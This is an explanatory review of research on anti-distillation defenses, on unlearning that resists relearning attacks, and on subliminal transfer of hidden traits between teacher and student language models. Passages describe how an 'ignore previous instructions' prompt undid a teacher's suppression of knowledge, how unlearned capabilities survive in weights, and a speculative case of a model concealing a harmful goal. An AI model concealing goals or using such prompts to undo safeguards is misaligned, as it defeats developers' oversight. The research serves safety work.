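Antidistillation sampling does not protect a model once someone downloads it, because the weights still produce the original logits. A separate program alters the probabilities using a proxy student.

The same is true of defenses that edit finished answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer receives it. The paper also tests skipping the rewrite and telling the teacher to write obscurely from the start, but students then scored within 3 percent of those trained on the original reasoning.

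Fang and colleagues' matrix is also added to an unchanged model. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) similarly adds a small trained module that corrects the logits of a frozen teacher. If the developer released such a part separately, users could leave it out. The developer could instead multiply the matrix into the model's last layer and release only the product, but the activations entering that layer would not change.

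There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the matrix hides much from someone with the weights. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix cannot increase $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, but it can leave it unchanged. Their matrix, the identity plus a low-rank correction, is normally invertible, and an invertible matrix preserves all the information in the logits. Any protection then comes from making that information misleading to a student that uses it directly.

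Nasty teachers, Teacher Scrambling and calibration change the released weights, so a user who runs the model gets the altered outputs. But students can learn from internal activations as well as from logits, so how well the protection works depends on what remains inside the model. Ma and colleagues found that their nasty teacher's internal representations separated the categories much as a normal network's did, and concluded that the training had mainly changed the last layer. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) likewise defends a language model by fine-tuning only its last layer. In both cases, the internal activations are normal or nearly so.

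Calibration can alter more of the network, but Zhan and colleagues' main experiments didn't test students that learn from activations, or whether fine-tuning could make the calibrated model a good teacher again.

Teacher Scrambling assumes that nobody can modify the weights, so it does not address fine-tuning. A fairly short round of training might restore a useful ranking with far less compute than training a new network. Scrambling therefore depends on weight-level protection, which itself needs something like scrambling to withstand distillation. A developer would have to combine the two and show that neither weakens the other. The developer would also have to keep every unprotected version private, since a copier would choose one of those as the teacher.

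### Tests against more capable copiers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of the simplest defenses, which edit or shorten a closed model's answers. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the answers that the teacher, Qwen3-14B, gave to 10,000 prompts. "Poisoning" means replacing some answers with plausible wrong ones. The last column shows how much each defense worsened the teacher's own answers, averaged over the three tests.

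| Defense | Student: math (%) | Student: code (%) | Student: conversation (1–10) | Loss to users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| Poisoning, 5% of answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7 |
| Poisoning, 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2 |
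| Poisoning, 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |

Only the math score after the removal of reasoning fell substantially among the 27 student scores. Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own math score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent, which made the product nearly useless for math. Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, which may have made copying easier. On the other hand, the copier used every answer and didn't try to detect or correct the wrong ones.

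Most tests of these defenses assume a similarly passive copier. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies what the copier can do. The paper describes a copier by three things. The query budget $Q$ is the number of requests it can make to the teacher, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts it has. If $Q$ is larger than $D$, the copier can repeat some prompts. The interface profile $P$ covers what the copier can send, how the provider processes the answer, and what comes back. Computation on the copier's own machines is not counted.

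The distinction between $Q$ and $D$ matters because good prompts can be harder to obtain than more answers to the same prompts. Libon and colleagues applied the framework to antidistillation sampling. As in the original tests, the copier had 5,231 math prompts, could submit each one once, and received only text. Cleaning up the collected text before training was enough to raise the student's accuracy well above the reported figure. The researchers warn that defenses tested only against weak copiers could give regulators and companies false assurance.

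In this framework, an open-weight model faces the strongest kind of copier. Only the copier's computing budget limits $Q$, and the interface includes every logit and activation, with no processing by the provider. The supply of useful prompts is the only one of the three limits that stays about the same.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a contest between a teacher and a student that adapts to the defense. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as training material. The best response of each side to the other is then

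$$\pi_{\text{student}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The released teacher makes valuable answers rarer, and the student gives extra weight to the valuable ones it receives. $\pi_{\text{student}}$ describes the student's weighted training data, and the limits on how far each side may depart from its starting distribution determine $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Antidistillation sampling approximates the teacher's response.

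In the experiments, the student could only reweight answers it already had, but this still raised its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by roughly half compared with passive training against the leading defenses. Against this student, a simpler defense that combines the teacher's predictions with a proxy student's protected almost as well as the slower ones, and it multiplied the teacher's running time on GSM8K by about 1.6 instead of 2.9. Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what a copier could recover, since a real one could also ask new questions. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) showed that further training of the student can also undo such defenses.

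### Useful outputs and unteachable ones

All these defenses face the same difficulty because, as Jiang points out, users pay for a model's ability to turn prompts into good answers, and a student learns that same ability. In Allouah and colleagues' equations, hiding valuable answers requires changing the teacher's original behavior. If no change is allowed, $\lambda$ is zero and there is no protection.

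The defenses work best when users don't need the information that a student model learns from. Someone who only reads the most likely answer doesn't need to know how the model ranks the other tokens, while a student can learn a lot from that ranking. Teacher Scrambling relies on this difference. But some users of open models also need the ranking, for example to sample varied answers or estimate the model's uncertainty. Even when users don't need it, someone trying to copy the model can still train a student on its answers.

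A developer could accept that most skills can be copied through distillation and worry only about the dangerous ones. If no user should have a skill, the model doesn't need to show it, so protecting it largely stops conflicting with making the model useful. The developer can then try to remove the skill from the model's outputs before anyone distills them.

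## Does distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network make the forgetting last?

Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network makes the forgetting last in small models. Lee and colleagues found that the distilled students regained the unlearned skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as models that had never learned it. Another of their experiments helps explain why unlearning alone doesn't last.

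### The models and the attacks

Lee and colleagues trained their small models from scratch, using the design of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. The language models had about 100 million weights. They trained the reference model on 1 billion tokens each of English, the language to keep, and Korean, the language to forget, and trained the oracle on only the English. They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss on 500,000 tokens of unseen text in each language, so a lower score means better knowledge of that language.

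The arithmetic models had about 300 million weights and were trained on equations and short word problems mixed with English text. Unlearning was meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The oracle's training data had more English in place of the multiplication and division problems, so the share of addition and subtraction was the same as in the reference model's data. The score for these models was the percentage of correct answers.

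Each relearning attack ran for 500 steps. For Korean, this covered about 8 million tokens, less than 1 percent of what the reference model was pretrained on. For arithmetic, it covered about 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. Lee and colleagues describe their attacker as significantly stronger than those in other unlearning research.

### Copying a model that never had the skill

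Many unlearning methods aim to make a model behave like an oracle, and *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) still treats this as the ideal result. A developer who had an oracle could simply release it, but Lee and colleagues used theirs to test the ideal case.

They trained two students to match each oracle. One started as the reference model, which had already learned Korean or multiplication, and the other started with random weights. Both trained with the same settings on the same mix of text, which included the Korean or the multiplication problems. Every student's KL divergence from its oracle fell to nearly zero.

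The researchers then attacked both students and the oracle. The student that started as the reference model relearned the forgotten skill quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the oracle. This held for both language and arithmetic, at every learning rate and for the attacker's best result.

The three models had nearly the same outputs but did not all relearn at the same speed, so a model's outputs don't determine how fast it can relearn. The two students had the same teacher, text and loss function, and differed only in their initial weights. A latent capability in the reference model's weights must therefore have survived the matching and sped up relearning, even though it had almost no effect on the outputs. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's behavior while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

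The comparison also rules out the possibility that distillation helps only because the large amount of extra training after unlearning erases the remnants. The student that began as the reference model received the same distillation and still relearned quickly.

The experiment implies that a developer who tests safety only by checking a model's answers, for example with the WMDP questions, can't tell a model that relearns quickly from one that relearns slowly. Better targets for unlearning wouldn't solve this problem either, because the outputs of a true oracle are already the ideal target. Lee and colleagues say only that training on outputs is "likely insufficient", and this caution is appropriate because they tested one loss function on two tasks.

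### Why matching the outputs leaves remnants

Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, the gradient of the distillation loss is zero and training stops changing the weights. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if only one contains remnants of the unlearned knowledge.

A toy model with two weights, $g$ and $k$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on a Korean prompt is $g \times k$, and a model that can handle Korean outputs 2. The reference model has $g = 1$ and $k = 2$. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is always 0.25.

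The oracle outputs 0. Training the reference model to match it takes one step, which lowers $g$ from 1 to 0 but $k$ only from 2 to 1.5. The output is now exactly 0, both slopes are zero, and $k$ stays at 1.5 however long training continues. A fresh model with both weights at 0.1 has almost the same output, 0.01. But when an attacker trains both models to output 2, they behave very differently:

| Steps of relearning | Output of the matched reference model | Output of the fresh model |
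|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The matched model relearns in three steps because $k$ is still large, so a change in $g$ immediately has a big effect on the output. In the fresh model both weights are small, so changing either one has little effect at first. Real networks have many layers whose effects multiply in a similar way, though a skill like Korean is spread over far more than two weights.

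Nothing like this could remain hidden in a model with a single weight, because its output would be 0 only if the weight were 0. Luong and Chen prove a general version of this for an idealized model that learned the unwanted material in fine-tuning and whose logits depend linearly on its weights. Training that model to match the oracle's logits also gives it the oracle's weights, so there are no remnants.

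The practical method, SHIFT, applies this idea without an oracle. It moves a copy of the model partway back toward its weights before fine-tuning, briefly retrains the copy on the retain set, and uses the change in the copy's predictions to estimate what the oracle would predict. The model then learns those estimates by distillation. On TOFU, the test with invented authors, SHIFT stayed close to the oracle even under relearning attacks.

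This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result. TOFU adds a small amount of knowledge to a finished model, and SHIFT can use the weights from before that addition. A model that learns Korean throughout pretraining has no earlier version with good English and no Korean. Output matching may therefore work much better for knowledge added late in training than for skills that developed alongside the model's other abilities.

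### Unlearning first, then distilling

In the experiment that a developer could copy, Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with models that had unlearned the skill by GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, then distilled each one into a fresh network of the same design. They call this method Unlearn-and-Distill.

The unlearning runs were short, with at most 100 steps in language and 10 in arithmetic for GradDiff and MaxEnt, and up to 500 in both for RMU. For each method, the researchers tried eight learning rates and chose the one that best balanced keeping and forgetting. The table shows some results before distillation. For language, a higher loss means worse performance.

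| Task and method | Skill to keep, before → after | Skill to forget, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Language, MaxEnt (loss) | 4.94 → 4.99 | 3.47 → 12.38 |
| Language, GradDiff at its highest learning rate (loss) | 4.94 → 5.08 | 3.47 → 35.13 |
| Arithmetic, MaxEnt (accuracy) | 87.5% → 79.5% | 86.8% → 1.3% |
| Arithmetic, RMU (accuracy) | 87.5% → 61.5% | 86.8% → 6.8% |

A loss of 3.47 means the model typically gave the correct Korean token a probability of about 3 percent. After MaxEnt, that probability was about 1 in 240,000. Gemma 2's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so the model was close to guessing evenly among all of them. GradDiff made the correct token far less likely than even guessing would. Both methods appeared to have eliminated the model's Korean while doing very little harm to its English.

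The fresh students then trained on the reference models' pretraining data for the same number of steps. Only the unlearning required labels, and it used less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas data filtering requires a decision about every document.

The student therefore reads a lot of Korean, but it is trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next token. A MaxEnt teacher's predictions for Korean are nearly uniform, and so are an untrained student's, so the two almost agree on Korean text from the start. The student gets detailed corrections on English but almost none that could teach it Korean. As it learns English, it only has to keep its Korean predictions nearly uniform.

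Lee and colleagues attacked the unlearned models, their distilled students and the models trained on filtered data. The students relearned considerably more slowly than their teachers with all three unlearning methods, in both language and arithmetic. Some of their relearning curves nearly matched those of the models trained on filtered data. The advantage also held when Lee and colleagues averaged over learning rates instead of choosing the best one for the attacker. They plot the results as curves and don't give a single figure for the slowdown, so its size is harder to compare with other work.

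### The weak result for RMU on arithmetic

In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, distillation slowed relearning less for the RMU model than for the GradDiff or MaxEnt models, but the RMU student still relearned more slowly than its teacher.

The RMU teacher answered 62 percent of addition and subtraction problems correctly, the skill it was meant to keep, compared with 80 percent for the MaxEnt teacher. It also got 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems right, the skill it was meant to forget, compared with 1.3 percent for MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues suggest that whether distillation succeeds can depend on how well the teacher separates the two skills.

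That makes sense, because MaxEnt works directly on the outputs that a student copies, while RMU affects them only indirectly. Accuracy may also understate how much knowledge remains, because it measures only the model's final answer. A teacher that gets a multiplication wrong might still give the right answer a fairly high probability, and a student trained on its logits would learn from that.

Changing RMU's learning rate didn't produce a teacher that had lost multiplication and division but was still good at addition and subtraction. At a lower rate, the model kept 76 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction but still got 23 percent of multiplication and division problems right. A higher rate cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 2.5 percent, but left only 44 percent on addition and subtraction.

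But the teacher's quality may not fully explain the result. RMU also separated the two languages poorly. Even its mildest setting raised the English loss from 4.94 to 5.46, while the Korean loss reached only 7.27, compared with 12.38 for MaxEnt. Yet Lee and colleagues describe only the arithmetic result as weak. Multiplication has more in common with addition than Korean has with English, so a student might reconstruct it more easily. With one weak result among six combinations of task and method, it's hard to tell which factor mattered more.

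### Why a fresh student doesn't inherit the remnants

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that training on the teacher's outputs passes on its behavior, including its failure at Korean, but not the remnants of Korean in its weights.

Bruce W. Lee, the paper's first author, develops this explanation in a blog post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. In his view, pretraining produces weights that are useful for many predictions at once, and what people recognize as a skill is one consequence of that structure, not a separate part that a developer could cut out. Unlearning usually changes the weights only a little, enough to break the link between the structure and the outputs. Fine-tuning then only has to restore the link, which takes much less training than rebuilding the structure. Lee says he has no formal argument that relearning must work this way.

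*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) provides independent evidence for part of this account, that unlearning can look successful in a model's outputs but remain incomplete inside the model. It compares the internal representations of unlearned models with those of a group of models retrained without the forget data. The unlearned models' representations often differed from those of the retrained models by more than the retrained models' differed from one another. These differences were concentrated in particular directions related to retraining, and they created a risk that relearning attacks could recover the information.

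Internal traces aren't always remnants of the unlearned data, though. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen internal representations of image models that had unlearned a category. The classifiers could still recognize many images in that category, but they could also do this with models that had never trained on it, because features learned from other images were enough. A trace therefore counts as a remnant only if it goes beyond what an oracle would have, which is why Lee and colleagues' comparison with an oracle is important.

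Evidence about memorized text fits the other half of the explanation, that a student doesn't automatically learn everything its teacher knows. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a student that memorized 706 examples from its training data. The researchers removed those examples and distilled a new student from a teacher that had trained on them. The new student memorized only four examples, none of them among the 706. However, the experiment changed the distillation text rather than the teacher's outputs, and memorizing a passage word for word is much narrower than learning a skill.

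*DUET* (2026) is a clearer example of a student copying a behavior without the thing that made it reversible. Instructions placed before each question made the teacher avoid questions about Harry Potter, which lowered its score on them from about 40 to 4.5. A further prompt telling it to ignore previous instructions brought the score back to 37.6. The distilled student's score stayed low under the same prompt because it had learned the behavior without needing the instructions. The test used prompts and not fine-tuning, so it didn't measure whether the student would relearn the material.

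Lee also draws on research into subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. By his account, this works only when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs then also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, which can transfer hidden traits. Training a fresh student that starts from different weights doesn't have this effect.

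He also offers a more speculative explanation. Networks handle cases similar to their training examples better than cases far from them. If the teacher's outputs never show a skill, then to use that skill a fresh student would have to go well beyond anything it has learned to do.

On this basis Lee suggests that distillation might also help with a model that behaves well while concealing a harmful goal, since a fresh student might copy the good behavior and not the goal. Neither experiment tested this. To make a model forget Korean, a developer can measure the teacher's Korean and suppress it before distillation. But nobody may know which of the teacher's outputs a concealed goal affects, so the developer would have no equivalent way to check that the student wasn't copying its effects.

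### Is a fresh network necessary?

Lee is pessimistic about less demanding methods. He suspects that any method that robustly removes a skill from an ordinary trained model will take more effort the more of the model's structure has to change. He thinks that significant damage to the network is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, and that developers still have to repair the model and test whether the skill returns.

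The oracle-matching experiment supports only part of this. It shows that one kind of training on outputs failed even with ideal targets, but it didn't test methods that try to find and remove the remnants directly.

Earlier research proposed that an unlearned model resists relearning better when its weights end up farther from the original ones. A fresh network is an extreme case, since it keeps none of the original weights. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that total distance is a poor guide, because random damage can also move a model a long way. Resistance depends more on whether the changes are concentrated in weights that the unwanted skill depends on and avoid those needed for other skills. A measure based on this idea predicted resistance more reliably than distance did across several unlearning methods and model families. Selectively pruning such weights also made relearning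 harder.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents MCU, a method that works on a model's minor components, the directions in which its internal representations vary least. The researchers saved the model at every stage of two unlearning runs, one with MCU and one without. They attacked each saved version and compared pairs that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material before the attack. On both datasets, the versions with MCU had lower accuracy afterward.

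These results make Lee's strongest claim look premature, because developers can improve resistance without training a whole new network. But doing better than another unlearning method is a lower standard than relearning as slowly as an oracle. Lee and colleagues' fresh students came close to that higher standard in their best cases, because a developer who distills into a fresh network can leave the remnants behind without having to find them.

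### What models this small can show

Small models were the right choice for separating behavior from latent capability because they let Lee and colleagues train an exact oracle, reuse the pretraining data for distillation, and vary only the student's initial weights. A single counterexample disproves the claim that two models with nearly identical outputs must relearn at the same speed, and the researchers found one in each of two quite different tasks.

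The size of the benefit in a commercial model is much less certain. The language reference model was trained on 2 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Google used for Gemma-2-2B, which is itself small for a commercial model. Its English loss of 4.94 means it was typically as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 140 equally likely ones. The arithmetic task was also narrow. Multiplication used only the numbers from 1 to 20, so a model could have memorized all 400 problems.

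The training data was also unusual because half of the language model's pretraining text was Korean, while material about a dangerous skill would normally be a tiny fraction of a model's data. No independent group seems to have repeated either experiment. Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B used UNDO, which starts from a partly noised copy instead of a fresh network, so it doesn't directly show how well Unlearn-and-Distill works at that size.

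Which skill is removed may matter even more than the size of the model. *DETER* (2026) includes a test that targets medical knowledge in models with 113 million weights, close to the size of Lee and colleagues' language models. The researchers counted how many tokens of text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, each model needed to bring its loss on such text down to that of a model trained on everything. A model trained on filtered data needed about 130,000 tokens, while one that had unlearned medicine by RMU needed about 170,000, or 1.34 times as many.

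Unlearning without distillation was much easier to reverse than data filtering in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but slightly harder in the *DETER* test. These results don't directly conflict, because the two studies used different skills and different criteria for when a skill counted as recovered. RMU had also done more damage than filtering in the *DETER* test, raising the loss on the retained subject closest to medicine by 0.96, compared with 0.49.

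The contrast is probably because an oracle starts with more relevant knowledge of medicine than of Korean. A model that was never trained on Korean has to learn almost the whole language, so the remnants in an unlearned model save an attacker a lot of training. But a model can quickly learn to predict medical writing it was never trained on if it has trained on plenty of other English text. A fresh student that relearns medicine as slowly as an oracle learns it may therefore still relearn it very quickly.

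Korean is also easy to recognize by its script, so a teacher can give uninformative predictions on Korean text and ordinary predictions on all other text. Dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with ordinary biology. If the teacher has to stay good at ordinary biology, the predictions the student copies may reveal some of the dangerous knowledge.

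## When does a forgotten capability pass to the student anyway?

A student can pick up a forgotten capability if the teacher's predictions on other text still depend on it. At every position, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for each token in the vocabulary, including tokens that don't appear in the text, so training on harmless text can pass on knowledge that isn't written in it. Traits can also pass through unrelated data by subliminal learning, which is usually strongest when the teacher and student come from the same model.

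### How harmless text leaks knowledge

The Unlearn-and-Distill team explains leakage with the example of a company that has data centers in Y and Z. A developer wants to keep the student from learning about the one in Y, so it removes every sentence about Y from the distillation text but leaves "The company's data center is in Z." The teacher has learned about both data centers, so after the word "in" it gives both Y and Z a high probability as the next token. The student is trained to match these probabilities, so it learns about both locations.

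Suppose the teacher gives Y and Z a probability of 0.45 each, while the student so far gives them 0.05 each. By the formula $q_i - p_i$, distillation pushes both logits up with a strength of 0.40. Ordinary training on the same sentence would push Z up with a strength of 0.95 and Y down with a strength of 0.05. The student learns about Y only because it is copying a teacher that gives Y a high probability.

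Unlearning should prevent this by lowering the teacher's probability for Y. But sentences about Y and Z can begin with the same words, so Y's probability also depends on the retain term. A term that rewards the actual next token raises the probability of Z and lowers that of Y. For MaxEnt in their WMDP tests, Lee and colleagues used a term that keeps the model's whole distribution on retain text close to the original model's. In the data-center example, that term would restore the probability of Y along with that of Z. The forget set may also miss other wordings that reveal Y, such as an article about where the company is hiring electricians.

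The same team saw Unlearn-and-Distill fail on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories for training very small models. They made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled its logits into a small student. The student was still vulnerable to relearning attacks. The team says data filtering would have prevented this. They gave no figures. A likely reason for the failure is that trees belong in many stories about parks, birds and gardens, so a teacher that still generates those stories well may reveal a lot about trees.

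A preliminary experiment left the teacher's knowledge intact and removed the forget data from the distillation text instead. The student still performed well on the forget data when its contexts resembled those of the retain data, as with the stories about trees in TinyStories. When the retain data was English and the forget data was Korean, removing the Korean text kept the student from picking up Korean. The teacher rarely expects a Korean word in an English sentence, so its predictions there reveal little Korean. Dangerous biology may also pass to the student, since its contexts seem to overlap with those of the retain data as the tree stories' did, but two settings are limited evidence.

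### Memorized answers in soft labels

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether knowledge can leak from a teacher even when the student has no pattern to guess from. They trained teachers to memorize a set of examples, trained students on the teachers' probabilities, or soft labels, for some of those examples, and tested the students on the rest. In all but one of the experiments below, the correct answers were random, so a student could do no better than chance unless the soft labels leaked information.

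| Teacher and task | Share of examples the student saw | Accuracy on the others | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, points on a plane, 3 random classes | 60% | about 50% | 33% |
| Linear model, 2 random classes | 80% | at least 99%, given enough examples | 50% |
| Network with one hidden layer, 100 random classes | varied | up to 100% | 1% |
| One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | varied | up to 100% | about 1% |
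| GPT-2, 1,000 random classes | 20%, 50%, 80% | 21%, 52%, 65% | 0.1% |

A student could discover the rule for addition, so the researchers used teachers that had memorized their examples without fully learning the rule. At a high temperature, students recovered sums that the teacher had memorized but they had never seen. They did no better than the teacher on sums that neither had seen.

In the linear model, the teacher multiplies 1,600 inputs $x$ by 1,600 weights $w$ and adds up the results to get one logit, $z = w \cdot x$, whose sign determines the class. Each example with its logit gives the student one equation for the weights. With 1,600 independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce the teacher's answer to every possible input. A student that sees 80 percent of the examples has 1,600 equations when there are 2,000 examples in total. The teacher can memorize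 random classes for up to about 3,100 examples, so between 2,000 and 3,100 examples, the student can recover everything the teacher memorized, including the 20 percent of answers the student never saw.

The student's starting weights don't affect this calculation, so using a fresh network offers no protection against this kind of leakage.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested where the information was in the one-hidden-layer case by removing every example of one class from the student's training data. The student could still recognize some examples of that class, but accuracy fell when they also set that class's entry to zero in the soft labels for the other examples. This supports changing the teacher's predictions before distillation, including those on retain text, instead of just removing text.

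Temperature made a large difference in the addition task. A temperature of 10 helped students learn from less data but also made more memorized answers leak. At 0.1, the soft labels were almost the same as plain correct answers, and what the student learned no longer depended on the teacher. Lee's team distilled at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to speed up distillation might therefore also increase leakage, although no one seems to have tested this with an unlearned teacher.

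All of these teachers still gave the memorized answers when tested directly. The experiments therefore apply most directly to a developer who filters the distillation text and leaves the teacher unchanged. They are also relevant to an unlearned teacher if unlearning suppressed its direct answers but left related predictions intact. The GPT-2 student started from pretrained weights. The researchers found no setting in which it recovered all the memorized answers.

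### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, who had suggested to Lee's team that they combine distillation with unlearning, reported subliminal learning with other colleagues in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes begins naming cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed, as with GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

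Their theory explains why a shared starting point helps. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from and $\theta_T$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. For an unrelated input, let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs change with the weights. If the teacher's weights have changed only a little, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J(\theta_T-\theta_0)$. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

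$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J(\theta_T-\theta_0), \qquad (\theta_T-\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J(\theta_T-\theta_0)\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The second expression is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. Those weights produce the trait, so the student can acquire it too. Networks with different starting weights are too far apart for this approximation, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them.

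In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended this theory and tested it on handwritten digits. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that the teacher's training ignored. They trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 75.2 percent of real digits correctly if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher, but 9.5 percent, no better than guessing, if it had started from different ones.

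This is the closest test of a truly fresh network, but it measured only what the student could do before any further training. The second student's digit outputs had never been trained and didn't match the teacher's, so the student might have learned useful internal features without being able to use them. A relearning test would have shown whether it learned digits unusually fast.

Capabilities can also pass through training data unrelated to them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, raising its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 percent. They then trained a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8 percent. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent after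 training on such answers, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. It reached 80.9 percent, though, when trained directly on letter counting.

A student can learn much more of a new skill from the teacher's probabilities than from its sampled text. Another experiment used a skill that the student had no trace of at the start, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. The teacher's predictions explained 92 percent of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38 percent, and those of a student trained only on the sampled text explained none. A simple linear formula explained 27 percent, so the first student had learned more than a linear trend.

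### Transfer between different models

Later work shows that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between many pairs of different models. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' number sequences, and counted how many students favored that animal more than every control student did. These are the results for versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model:

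| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

For larger OLMo models, the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when their initial weights and pretraining data both differed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student can decode a hidden signal only if its internal structures resemble the teacher's, and concludes that the two must start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues' results count against that conclusion. Perhaps training on similar data sometimes produces enough resemblance by itself.

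The gap between same-model and different-model pairs largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's logits. The student wrote ordinary text, the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token, and the researchers removed text that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

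Much of this was ordinary leakage, as in the data-center example. Although the text never mentioned the teacher's animal, the teacher ranked tokens related to it among its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer. Transfer almost vanished between a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student.

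### What a fresh network avoids

None of these studies of subliminal learning used an unlearned teacher, so applying their results to Unlearn-and-Distill is an inference. A student that starts from the teacher's base model keeps that model's remnants of the forgotten capability, and training on the teacher's outputs may also move its weights closer to the teacher's. A fresh network starts without those remnants and probably avoids most of that movement, but it can still learn from any traces of the capability in the teacher's output probabilities.

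Lee's explanation for why fresh students lose the remnants relied partly on the claim that subliminal learning requires shared weights. The newer results show that his explanation was too strong, but they don't contradict his team's measurements, because those students relearned slowly.

Tang and colleagues also found that a student that had completed only 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from later teachers, while students at 4,000 steps could acquire the preference. This favors fresh networks, but a fresh network is this unreceptive only early in distillation. By the end, it is a working language model that is still learning from the same teacher. The distillation text is also very varied, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad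 range of subjects.

The developer should also give the fresh network its own random initial weights. Reusing the random seed from the teacher's pretraining would give the student the same initial weights as the teacher, which was the condition for transfer in the digit experiment. The effect might be small in a language model, because pretraining changes the weights far more than in the theory, but using a new seed takes no extra work. A reused seed is easy to miss. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models, supposedly with different initial weights, had not been given different seeds for them.

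### Checking a teacher before distilling it

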